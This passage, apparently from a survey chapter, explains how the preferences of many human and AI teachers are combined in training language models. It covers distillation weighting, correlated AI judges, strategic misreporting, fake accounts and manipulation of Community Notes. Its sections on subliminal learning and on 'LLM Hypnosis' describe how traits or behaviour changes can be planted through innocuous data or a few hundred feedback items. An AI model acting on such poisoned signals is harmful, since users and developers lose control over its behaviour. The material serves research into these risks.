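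$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_k)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g)-\log Z,\qquad g(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_k q_k(y)^{w_k},$$

where Z makes the probabilities in g add up to one. A KL divergence is zero when its two arguments are equal and positive otherwise, so the best student is g, the normalised geometric average.

The arithmetic average of 0.5 and 0.001 is 0.25, so the first student recommends something 25% of the time. For the second student, the geometric averages are 0.022 for recommending and 0.707 for not recommending, and dividing the first by their sum gives 3%. To raise this to 25%, the more willing teacher would need 84% of the weight. If the reluctant teacher's probability fell to one in a million, with equal weights, the first student would still recommend something 25% of the time, but the second would do so only 0.1% of the time, so one teacher can nearly veto a response under the geometric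 average.

A near-veto is useful if the response that one teacher rarely gives is a lethal dose. In a disagreement about values, it gives the most influence to the most certain teacher, and a model's certainty may come from how it was trained rather than from agreement among the people who taught it. In the equal-weights example, with the penalty strength β at 0.1, the student gave B more than 99% of the time, although 55 of its 100 human teachers preferred A. If that student then teaches alongside a model that gives A and B equally often, their student under the geometric average gives A only about 7% of the time, because the first teacher nearly vetoes it.

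### One specialist for each prompt

In 2026, several developers use *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, which assigns one teacher to each prompt. They first train separate specialists, for example in mathematics, coding and conversation. The student then writes a response to a prompt, and the specialist in that prompt's subject gives its own probabilities for the next word at each position in the response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. "On-policy" means the student trains on its own text, so it learns how to continue after its own mistakes.

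The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an early version, in which the student matched or exceeded the strongest teacher in most domains. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger one with twelve specialists, including ones for human preference, safety and knowing when not to answer. Using a single specialist per prompt saves money because adding teachers doesn't raise the cost of running them.

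When only one teacher supervises a prompt, minimizing the KL divergence in either direction gives the same best student, a copy of that teacher. The choice between averages then no longer matters, and the weights only specify which teacher handles which subject. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers who combine teachers must also choose how disagreement between them affects the student's target. Routing settles that disagreement in advance by assigning each prompt to one teacher, so it doesn't appear in the training data.

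The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually full list. Beam is a model from the company Reflection, which trained two teachers from the same starting model. The agentic teacher specialises in coding, reasoning and using software tools, and the alignment teacher in safety, accuracy, following instructions and helpfulness. For each response the student writes, Reflection draws one of the two teachers at random, with these probabilities:

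| Training tasks | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics, coding and search | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use, reasoning-only datasets | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use, mixed datasets | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following and long documents | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation, admitting ignorance, identity and safety | 0% | 100% |

The random draws in the middle rows train the student towards a geometric average of the two teachers, even though they resemble the random dictatorship described earlier, where each teacher's view survives in proportion to its chance of selection. The student isn't told which teacher was drawn, so over many responses it minimises the average of the two divergences. Reflection measures both from the student to the teacher, and the geometric average minimises their average. Suppose that in the mixed tool-use tasks the agentic teacher chooses an action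 half the time and the alignment teacher chooses it once in a thousand times. A true lottery between the teachers would produce the action 30% of the time, but the best student produces it about 6% of the time. If the two teachers' rates are swapped, the best student produces it 1.6% of the time, so the agentic teacher can also make an action rare when the alignment teacher often chooses it.

The top and bottom rows show which teacher's values apply to which tasks. If a user asks whether to move a parent into a care home, the closest training tasks are conversations, which only the alignment teacher supervised. If the user asks the student to search for local homes and choose one, the closest tasks are searches, which only the agentic teacher supervised. Reflection trained that teacher to complete tasks, so any view it has about leaving the choice to the family is probably a by-product. The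 gap in alignment supervision is smaller for obvious dangers, because Reflection trained the alignment teacher on harmful tool use as well as harmful conversation.

Reflection tested whether the merged student had a "split brain", with one teacher's habits in some contexts and the other's elsewhere. It placed hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations, and the student's reasoning did not get significantly worse. However, models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they showed the alignment teacher's behaviour. The test mainly measured whether reasoning skill survives in conversation, rather than whether the alignment teacher's values survive in the middle of a long coding task, which is probably more important for an agent.

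Merging also changed the student's behaviour on safety, even though the alignment teacher had all the weight on that subject. During its own reinforcement learning, that teacher had become 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests and 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones, in relative terms. During distillation, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9%. The student therefore didn't copy the teacher exactly, perhaps because training on other subjects changed the same parameters.

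### Weights that nobody set

A subject's share of the prompts is a poor guide to its influence on the student. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained a small student with three specialists, in mathematics, coding and following instructions. Instruction-following tasks made up 20.3% of the prompts but supplied only 0.99% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the training loss averaged over, because their answers are short. An instruction-following prompt therefore had about 1/25 the weight of an average prompt from the other subjects.

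The student did worst at following instructions, scoring 6.2 points lower than a student that learned from a single specialist. In mathematics, it scored 1.9 points lower. Overall, it closed only 35.6% of the gap between its starting point and the specialists. Gao and colleagues found little sign that disagreement between teachers was the main cause of this shortfall. They gave each subject a planned share of the tokens, shifted training towards subjects where the student was furthest from its teacher, and updated the student's probabilities more often. These changes raised the figure to 83.4%.

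When every token counts equally, the teacher whose subject needs the longest answers has the most influence, just as the people who do the most work have the most influence when their comparisons are pooled. Values are especially likely to get too little weight, because a refusal or an admission of ignorance can take one sentence, while a coding task can run to thousands of words. MiMo's training loss removes this effect by dividing by the length of each response. Beam's loss averages over all the tokens in a batch, so long agentic responses count for more. Beam's student still scored slightly higher than the alignment teacher on tests of instruction following and of avoiding false claims, so any imbalance did no visible harm on those tests.

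When several teachers score the same text, how much each one disagrees with the student acts as another weight. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, combined teachers by multiplying their probabilities, with no explicit weights. One teacher came from a different, larger starting model than the student. Its contribution to the target was 5.2 times the size of the other teacher's, and much of that came from preferences it had before its specialist training. A mathematics specialist might, for instance, pass on a preference for long answers that is unrelated to mathematics.

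Xu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each teacher's probabilities by those of the model it started from, then applying the result to the student's starting probabilities. The ratio fell to 1.44. With three teachers, mathematics scores were 4.1 points higher than with the uncorrected method, though scores for science and instruction following were 1.3 points lower. The correction also affects whose values the student acquires, because the student picks up whatever each teacher learned during its specialist training, including style, and otherwise keeps the preferences of its own starting model.

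### Reliability weights for AI teachers

A prompt may need several kinds of expertise, such as a mathematical derivation that the student must check with code and present in a fixed format. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distill What You Trust*, therefore set the teachers' weights separately for each word. Their measure of reliability is how far a teacher's probabilities have moved from those of the model all the specialists started from. The idea is that specialist training changes a model most in its own subject. Because some teachers move more than others everywhere, they divide each teacher's movement by its own average, which gives a score r_k. The weight is then

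$$w_k=\frac{r_k^{\gamma}}{\sum_j r_j^{\gamma}},$$

where a larger γ concentrates the weight on the highest scores. With γ at 2, a teacher that has moved 1.5 times its average gets 80% of the weight against one that has moved 0.75 times its average.

On prompts that each belonged to one subject, equal weights closed 54% of the gap between the untrained student and the specialists, and reliability weights closed 91.5%. Routing prompts by known subject labels did slightly better than the reliability weights. On a set that included many prompts combining two subjects, the reliability weights closed 98% of the gap. So on mathematics, coding and instruction following, averaging all the specialists equally loses much of their advantage over the untrained student.

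For values, this kind of reliability could mislead, because it measures how much training changed a teacher's preferences, and training can change them a lot for the worse. If one developer trained its model heavily to recommend care homes and another left its model undecided, the first model would get most of the weight on that question. Sun and colleagues call their score a proxy, and they tested it on tasks where specialist training had mostly made the teachers better. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) keeps one main teacher per prompt but has the others assess the same text. Their assessments are used to limit updates that would damage what they taught, which gives them something closer to a right to object than a vote.

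### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher may influence a student on a subject even when it is given no weight there. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In the set-up that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, developers instruct a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on these sequences, which contain no mention of cats, sometimes acquires the trait anyway, naming the cat as its favourite animal or making cat puns in ordinary answers.

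Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a small Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a Google Gemma model. The effect didn't appear when teacher and student came from different base models. One explanation is that the trait slightly changes the probabilities the teacher assigns to everything, including numbers. A student with nearly the same parameters can match those small changes most easily by changing its own parameters in the same way, which also gives it the trait. Filtering the numbers for suspicious content doesn't help, because no single number carries the trait.

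Researchers dispute how far this applies to large-scale training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's parameters may have less to worry about. It is hard to check whether the OpenAI results depend on LoRA, since OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

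Beam's two teachers and its student all started from the same model, so they meet the shared-base condition. The agentic teacher could in principle pass on an attitude through mathematics and code, subjects for which the routing list excludes the alignment teacher. This could explain the shift in refusals during merging, but so could ordinary interference between subjects. A developer could test for the effect by giving the agentic teacher a harmless, conspicuous preference and checking whether the student expresses it in conversation.

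### Panels of AI judges

When models act as judges, developers often ask several and count their votes, on the theory that models from different companies make different mistakes. The benefit depends on how far their errors are *correlated*. The correlation is 0 if one judge's error reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err on the same items. For n judges whose votes have the same variance σ² and the same pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of the average vote is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. Independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n, so the panel is worth

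$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. No number of further judges with the same correlation could raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 2.

Measured correlations are close to that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges, including three leading models from mid-2026, on choosing the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for products in online shops.

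| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, choosing between responses | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading and small models together | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

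Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models that were right about 92% of the time on a standard benchmark, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

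Unanimity among judges is weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The full panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

Weighting the judges' votes barely helped. Even when the weights were based on the correct answers, the standard methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The Dawid-Skene algorithm scored 70.7% on the main set, slightly worse than a plain majority vote, because it treats agreement between judges as evidence of reliability, even when they share a mistake.

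A panel with more effective votes can also be less accurate. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the majority of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time with only 1.4 effective votes. This can happen because the formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, and mediocre judges can be fairly independent. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to learn which judges err together and which way of counting votes works best. When they applied a method for choosing how to count votes to eight other datasets, it picked a plain majority each time.

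These studies all need a definition of error. For Kohli's sentence pairs, an error was any answer that differed from the majority of 100 people, so on ambiguous sentences the models may have shared an interpretation rather than made a mistake. On the same material, samples of ten people's answers were worth between four and six independent votes, although this estimate treats the people as interchangeable. Ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation between the models' errors, because the correlation was at least as high on the benchmark with fixed answers.

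The same doubt applies to judgements about safety. On a dataset of safety preferences, the three leading models matched the recorded answer only 71% of the time, and their correlation rose to 0.60. Some of their apparent errors may reflect a view about safety that the models share and the dataset's labellers don't. A student trained on the panel's verdicts would acquire that view. If the developer kept only the examples on which the judges agree, as many do, the data would contain no sign of disagreement. The large survey by researchers at Meta, described earlier, found that leading models' values cover only a small part of the range that people hold. Nine models asked about the care-home case might all vote the same way for that reason, so their agreement would be little evidence of how people divide.

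### Whose judgements the judges repeat

AI judges may also agree more with some groups of people than with others. Jha, whose study of experts and crowdworkers appeared in the section on expertise, gave 2,500 comparisons from that study to each of three open models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google. On items where a judge gave a consistent answer, all three agreed more often with the majority of crowdworkers than with the majority of experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The first judge matched the crowdworkers 53.8% of the time and the experts 46.9%.

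The effect is modest, and its size depends on the analysis. With all items included, the differences shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three are no longer clearly different from zero. An earlier run of one judge on half as many items did not meet the standard Jha had set in advance. The judges were also inconsistent. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed their preference on between 24% and 45% of items. When only the required answer format changed, one judge gave the same preference on just 47% of items.

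The cause may be that companies train such models on preferences from paid crowdworkers, so the models have learned the crowd's taste. Jha offers this as an untested hypothesis, since it is unknown who produced the three models' training data. If it is right, a developer who adds an AI judge to a pool of crowdworkers and experts is partly counting crowdworkers twice. The most consistent judge leaned least towards the crowd, which contradicted Jha's first explanation and remains unexplained.

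Beam's alignment teacher makes it possible to follow such a chain further back. One part of it begins with written principles. Reflection's staff ranked safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant first, then accuracy and following instructions, then helpfulness. For safety, a model received the company's policy along with a request and drafted several answers. A judge model removed the drafts that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the reasoning in the rest so that it no longer recited the policy, and the alignment teacher trained on the result without seeing the policy at all. People wrote the rules, but models decided what the rules meant in most individual cases. (Some companies have also asked the public to help write such principles.)

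Training for helpfulness begins with human judgements. Every two weeks, annotators compared responses to 200–300 prompts, with five people judging each pair. Reflection used these judgements to calibrate a judge model for testing and a reward model for training, and the reward model then scored the alignment teacher's answers. The calibration worked well on average. The judge model predicted that people would prefer Beam to a rival model 56.5% of the time, and they preferred it 56.3% of the time.

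The first step removes most of the value disagreements. For each pair, Reflection recorded the average rating of the three annotators who agreed most as the verdict and ignored the other two. Suppose five people rate a pair from 1 (the first response is much better) to 5 (the second is much better), and their ratings are 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. The average of all five is 3, a tie, but the average of the closest three is 4.3, a clear win for the second response. This is a sensible way to remove careless clicks. But if annotators divided like the care-home teachers, about 93% of panels of five would contain people from both sides, and the rule would usually discard the smaller side's ratings. A judge model calibrated on those verdicts would be accurate, but the alignment teacher and the student would learn from it that nearly everyone agrees.

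Older judgements also influence Beam. Reflection often took its demonstrations from earlier versions of its own model, and it used other developers' models to write some of the answers that its teachers learned from or competed against. Each of those models had its own annotators, principles and rules for settling disagreements. The routing list doesn't include their influence on Beam, and Reflection would find it hard to estimate.

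## How teachers can manipulate equal and weighted schemes

Most of the schemes so far assume that teachers report what they actually prefer. But a teacher who knows how the developer combines comparisons can sometimes get a better result by reporting something else.

Suppose the 55 care-home teachers who rank the responses A-B-C learn that B will win under the Borda rule. They already rank A first, so they can't raise it, but they can lower B by falsely ranking it below C. If m of them submit A-C-B and the other 45 teachers stay sincere, A's total stays at 1.10 and B's falls to 1.45 − m/100. A overtakes B once 36 of the 55 misreport. The other 45 can't retaliate by lowering A, because they already rank it last.

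False rankings backfire when too many teachers submit them. If all 55 misreport, the totals are 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B. With the penalty strength β at 0.1, the student then gives A 75% of the time, C 20% and B 5%. One family in five gets C, a refusal, although all 100 teachers prefer B to it.

Whether a single false ranking helps the teacher who gives it depends on how hard the student is trained. With β at 0.1, the false ranking raises the chance of A from about 0.5% to 0.6% and C almost never appears, so the teacher gains slightly. With β at 1, it also makes C noticeably more common, so it helps only a teacher who thinks B is less than about 40% as good as A, on a scale where C is worth zero.

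Majority labels remove this opportunity in the care-home case, because A wins and the 45 who oppose it have already voted against it. Max-min training creates a different opportunity, because it helps whichever group seems worst off. In the earlier max-min example, the student gave A 29% of the time and both groups' satisfaction was 0.714. If the larger group claimed to value B at 0.2 instead of 0.6, the student would give A 44% of the time. The larger group's true satisfaction would rise to 0.778, and the smaller group's would fall to 0.556.

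### Strategyproof training

A training procedure is *strategyproof* if no teacher can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the other teachers do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this condition as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(\pi(D_i, D_{-i}))\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big],$$

where D_i is teacher i's honest data, D̃_i is any false data, D_−i is everyone else's data, π is the resulting student and u_i is its value to teacher i.

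They prove that two existing methods for learning from diverse teachers, max-min training and maximising average welfare, fail this test. Their example for the second method has two teachers who each care about only one feature of a response. We can call these features detail and warmth. The first response has 0.5 of each, and the second has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both teachers report honestly, the first response wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the teacher who likes detail pretends to dislike warmth just as strongly, the first response's total falls to 0.5 and the second wins. That teacher's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other's falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, one strategic teacher can push average welfare close to zero, however much data the developer collects.

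Requiring strategyproofness also limits the average welfare a method can guarantee. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or choose only between two fixed options. Following one voter works badly when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and choosing between two options works badly when both are nearly worthless. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to prove that with k teachers, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the achievable average welfare, which is 1% for 100 teachers.

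One way to limit manipulation is to restrict the problem and replace the average with a median. Suppose five teachers want answers of 100, 200, 300, 500 and 900 words. The average is 400, but the teacher who wants 900 can raise it to 900 by asking for 3,400. The median is 300, and it stays there however much that teacher exaggerates.

Their method first fits a separate reward model to each teacher, with scores that are weighted sums of known features. It then takes the median weight on each feature. Because the fitted weights are uncertain, it judges each possible student by the worst result that the plausible medians allow, and picks the student that does best on this measure. With high probability, teacher i's gain from misreporting is at most a constant times

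$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per teacher and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The factor κ_i is smaller when the teacher's comparisons cover more of the ways the student could behave. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the bound.

The students also approach the highest average welfare as the numbers of teachers and comparisons grow, but part of the error bound is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of teachers and n is the number of comparisons from each. Doubling the number of teachers therefore requires about four times as many comparisons from each one to keep that part from growing. The guarantee also assumes that the student can vary each feature independently of the others, which isn't true of features like recommending and declining.

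The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly teachers feel, even when they report it honestly. If 55 teachers give a feature a weight of 1 and 45 give it −3, the average is −0.8 but the median is 1. The proof relies on the median being close to the average in a large pool, but a pool divided like this would not meet that condition, however large it was.

A developer can also test a scheme for weaknesses by having a computer search for the false feedback that would benefit a teacher most. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that a weak search can miss lies that a stronger one would find, so a scheme can pass the test and still be open to manipulation.

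### Following a randomly drawn teacher

Random dictatorship draws one teacher at random and follows that person's preferences, so no teacher has a reason to lie. A teacher's report matters only if that teacher is drawn, and then an honest report produces exactly what the teacher wants. Again assuming that people's values are weighted sums of fixed features, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the method is strategyproof. They also prove that it is *unanimous*, meaning that if all teachers have the same preferences, the student follows those preferences.

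As in the earlier result about shares of labels, a single model can have the same average effect on every teacher as the lottery, so developers don't need a separate model for each person. In some cases the match is only approximate, but it improves as the model's parameters grow.

In the care-home case, an equal lottery gives A 55% of the time and B 45%. With the two sets of satisfaction scores from the section on equal weighting, the lottery achieves 77% and 72% of the best possible average. The Borda rule achieves 100% with the first set but 38% with the second.

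The lottery's welfare is much lower in the worst case. If 100 teachers each love a different response and all like the same compromise almost as much, the lottery never picks the compromise and achieves about 1% of the possible welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the loss has no limit if teachers can also end up worse off than under random choice. This can happen when most people lean slightly one way and a few strongly prefer the other. But in their four datasets of human preferences, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the lottery lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare.

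Drawing one teacher at random to decide is a form of equal voting in one sense, because every teacher has the same chance of being drawn. Groups get influence in proportion to their size, whereas under majority rule 49 of 100 teachers can lose every time. But the method doesn't always follow the majority. If 99 teachers want the student to refuse to help with a burglary and one wants it to help, the student helps 1% of the time. To prevent this, a developer would have to rule out some responses before the draw.

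The scheme is strategyproof with any set of chances, equal or unequal, including 100% for one teacher, provided the developer fixes them before seeing the reports. Weights based on agreement, test scores or reputation don't meet this condition, because a teacher's answers affect that teacher's weight.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary pooled training becomes strategyproof when teachers make almost no random errors and the student faces the same pairs of responses in use as in training. This is compatible with the Borda example. In their setting, a teacher who falsely reports preferring C to B is worse off whenever the student has to choose between those two. A heavily optimised student that can give any of the three responses almost never gives C, so the lie does the teacher no harm.

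### Extra accounts

Someone who submits 50 copies of their report can outweigh people who each submit one honest report. In the care-home case with the Borda rule, supporters of A could win by adding 36 accounts that rank the responses A-B-C. They would need the same number of false rankings, because a duplicate and a false ranking each close the gap between the two totals by the same amount. In pooled training, they could also gain influence without extra accounts by each submitting more comparisons.

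Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study voting rules that are *false-name-proof*, meaning no voter gains by casting the same ballot several times, and that satisfy *participation*, meaning no voter is better off staying at home. Under a rule with both properties, false-name-proofness ensures that a duplicate ballot can't help the voter who casts it, and participation ensures that it can't hurt them, so it can't change the result. The result can therefore depend on which opinions voters hold, but not on how many voters hold each one.

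This rules out ordinary voting. The rule must give the same result whether teachers split 55 to 45, one to one or 99 to one. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no such rule can also treat all options alike unless it uses chance. They also describe the rules Vincent Conitzer found in 2008 for the case where chance is allowed and voters may cast several different ballots. The most responsive of these draws two options at random. If everyone prefers the same one, it wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides. For the care-home responses, this rule picks B half the time, A a third of the time and C a sixth of the time, whatever the sizes of the two groups.

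Developers who want the number of teachers holding a view to affect the result need to know who the teachers are or make extra accounts costly. This is easier with hired contractors than with feedback from millions of users.

### Earning influence and spending it

Weighted schemes make new accounts less useful to a manipulator, since they have no record. But they let a teacher earn influence on one kind of question and use it on another. A teacher could build up a high log-odds weight on questions with known answers, then vote dishonestly on a question like the care-home one without losing any of that weight, because no answer to it would count as a mistake.

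A wrong score can also reinforce itself. Some methods described earlier judge teachers by how well they match the model's own predictions. If a coordinated group gains weight under such a method, the model moves towards the group's view, which makes the group look more reliable and teachers who disagree look less reliable. If the developer later uses that model to judge new teachers, the error carries over into the next round of training. Equal voting avoids this feedback loop because a duplicate account adds only its own vote.

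The best measurements of such effects come from Community Notes, which looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the published Community Notes code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. When a coordinated minority voted down helpful notes from one side, the algorithm suppressed at least 90% of them once the group made up between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate. Helpful notes from the other side were largely unaffected.

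The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with its final decisions. In a simulation where dishonest raters worked independently and voted down every helpful note, the filter caught them while they were rare but failed when they made up about 12% of the pool. By then, they had shifted the decisions enough to look like reliable raters.

Even when every simulated rater was honest, the algorithm left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished in good conditions and over 80% in bad ones. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, it left only 1.3% unpublished. Much of the problem therefore comes from having few ratings per note, which is also a problem for developers who collect one judgement per comparison.

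*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite risk, that a coordinated group could get a poor note published. It used real ratings from X but only simulated the manipulation. Among notes that scored below the median, up to 10.7% could cross the threshold for publication with fewer than ten extra ratings. The figure fell to 1.0% for notes in the bottom quarter and to zero for notes the algorithm already rated unhelpful. Even a rating of "not helpful" could sometimes raise a note's score, so an honest critic might help a note by accident.

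These figures cover only the core of the algorithm. X uses further safeguards, and a note that becomes visible attracts new ratings that may hide it again. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X, which gives them unusual knowledge of the system and a stake in its reputation. Truong and colleagues had to invent their raters' true opinions, and some of their results change a lot with those assumptions.

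Neither study trained a language model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) did, and found that a few hundred pieces of user feedback could change a model's behaviour for all its users, even when mixed with harmless feedback. By contrast, the guarantees for medians and random dictatorship are proved for simplified mathematical models, and it is uncertain how well they would hold in large-scale training.

### What defences cost an honest minority

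Tournesol, a platform where people compare YouTube videos to decide which deserve a wider audience, combines several defences. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which had processed over 190,000 comparisons from more than 10,000 active users by September 2024.

Tournesol assigns trust to users whose email addresses come from organisations where creating many accounts is hard, such as the World Health Organization. Trusted users can vouch for others, but no user's trust can exceed 1. EigenTrust, the recursive scheme described earlier, has no such limit. Hoang and colleagues prove that with Tournesol's settings, one person's vouching can add at most four units of trust to the whole network.

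For each video, untrusted users together can add extra weight of at most 2 plus 10% of the trusted users' total. If the 100 care-home teachers were all fully trusted, this limit would be 12. A thousand fake accounts supporting A would then raise A's share of the weight from 55% to only 60%, below the two-thirds it needs to overtake B in a Borda fit.

Now suppose the 55 teachers who prefer A work for large institutions, while the other 45 are family carers with ordinary email addresses and nobody to vouch for them. The carers share an allowance of 7.5, so each counts for one-sixth of a vote. A wins with 88% of the weight, although nobody has cheated. If someone then added fake accounts, the accounts would share the same allowance and each carer would count for even less.

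Tournesol also gives private ratings half weight, because outsiders can't check them for manipulation. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that people may need privacy when they support a video that criticises their government or employer. Those people must either accept half weight or risk retaliation by rating publicly.

A form of median then combines the users' scores and pulls the result towards zero. One fully trusted user can change a video's score by at most 0.1, so three on their own can't raise it above 0.3. This protects against a few hijacked accounts, but it also holds back videos that matter to only a few people. In simulations, tighter limits worked better when there were many untrustworthy users, and looser ones were more accurate when most users were honest. The simulated untrustworthy users had preferences exactly opposite to the honest users' average, as a sincere minority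 might.

X relies partly on ratings that it requests from contributors, since a coordinated group can't easily control whom X asks. It recalculates each note's score from these ratings alone and holds the note back if the score changes too much. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X asked a random 1% of contributors, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to manipulate a note. They consider this better than stricter identity checks, which would exclude some honest contributors. Another safeguard recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, though some of them may be dedicated volunteers.

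A developer can also let reputations decay, which limits how long a teacher can exploit an old record. If every past result loses 10% of its weight each month, a year-old result counts for 28% as much as a new one. Decay doesn't stop a teacher who keeps earning points on easy questions while misreporting on contested ones. It also favours people who can work regularly. A teacher who judges ten comparisons every month builds up a record worth 100 new ones, while someone who judges ten every three months, perhaps because they are caring for a parent, never gets above 37.

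## Who is entitled to set the weights

A developer decides how much each teacher counts by capping the votes of unverified accounts, by giving older results less weight, or even by hiring 40 contractors and giving them one vote each. People who dislike the result can ask what entitled the developer to decide this, and the answer depends partly on what the teachers are there to do.

### Three roles for teachers

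Coyne distinguishes three roles that teachers can have. In the *extension* role, teachers apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to examine. If they depart from what the developer would have said, the developer has no reason to defer to them. In the *evidence* role, teachers know something the developer doesn't, such as whether a dose is safe or whether a community finds a joke offensive. The developer would be irrational to ignore them but still makes the decision. In the *authority* role, teachers' verdicts bind the developer because of who the teachers are, even if the developer thinks the verdicts are wrong.

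Coyne doubts that a single annotator could have this kind of authority. A group might gain it, like a small legislature, if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to follow the group's decisions.

| Role | Whom to hire | How to check their work | How to count votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Test questions, agreement between teachers | Majority labels |
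| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between teachers | Majority labels |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Neither | Vote shares |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither | Whatever is fair |

Each role also suggests different weights. A developer that wants teachers to extend its own judgement can weight them by their scores on its test questions. If it wants evidence about facts, it can use the log-odds rule. For evidence about opinion, it can reweight the pool to match the population. If the teachers have authority because they represent the public, a random sample with equal weights is the natural starting point.

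In the care-home case, a developer using teachers as an extension can choose A or B and treat everyone who disagrees as mistaken. A developer collecting evidence about opinion learns that people divide 55 to 45, and then decides what to do. If the teachers have authority, their votes decide, but someone must first choose a rule for counting them, because majority labels lead to A and vote shares lead to B. Coyne calls majority rule the usual default, partly because people who lose one vote can win others, but that reason does not apply to a group that loses every time.

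Published projects use all three roles. The InstructGPT team wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", which is a clear case of extension. Anthropic's researchers in 2022 let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them for agreement, so Coyne classifies this work as evidence. He places the jury system of Gordon and colleagues under authority because it asks users to decide whose labels should count. That classification is generous, since the developer chooses the jurors and uses a computer to predict their votes without consulting them.

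Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of a project. Suppose a developer recruits a perfectly representative sample of the public to find out what people think, but keeps only applicants who agree with its staff on at least 75% of a screening test. If 30% of the test questions resemble the care-home case and the staff prefer B, the 55 teachers who prefer A can agree with the staff on at most 70% of the test. They all fail, and the public looks unanimous because the remaining 45 all prefer B. The 75% figure is realistic, since the InstructGPT team used it as a soft cut-off, though it wasn't trying to represent the public.

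Vague instructions cause a subtler problem. If a developer asks only for the more "harmless" response, one teacher may apply company policy, another their own view, and a third their community's standards. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why teachers agree so little. He is most concerned about companies that advertise independent judgement while keeping control, because responsibility for harm may then seem to pass to the teachers.

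Some combinations make sense. A jury's verdict has authority both because the jurors have examined the evidence and because the court drew them at random, and a pool of teachers could have both kinds of authority. A developer might also want its own standard to follow expert opinion, in which case the teachers who extend that standard should be experts.

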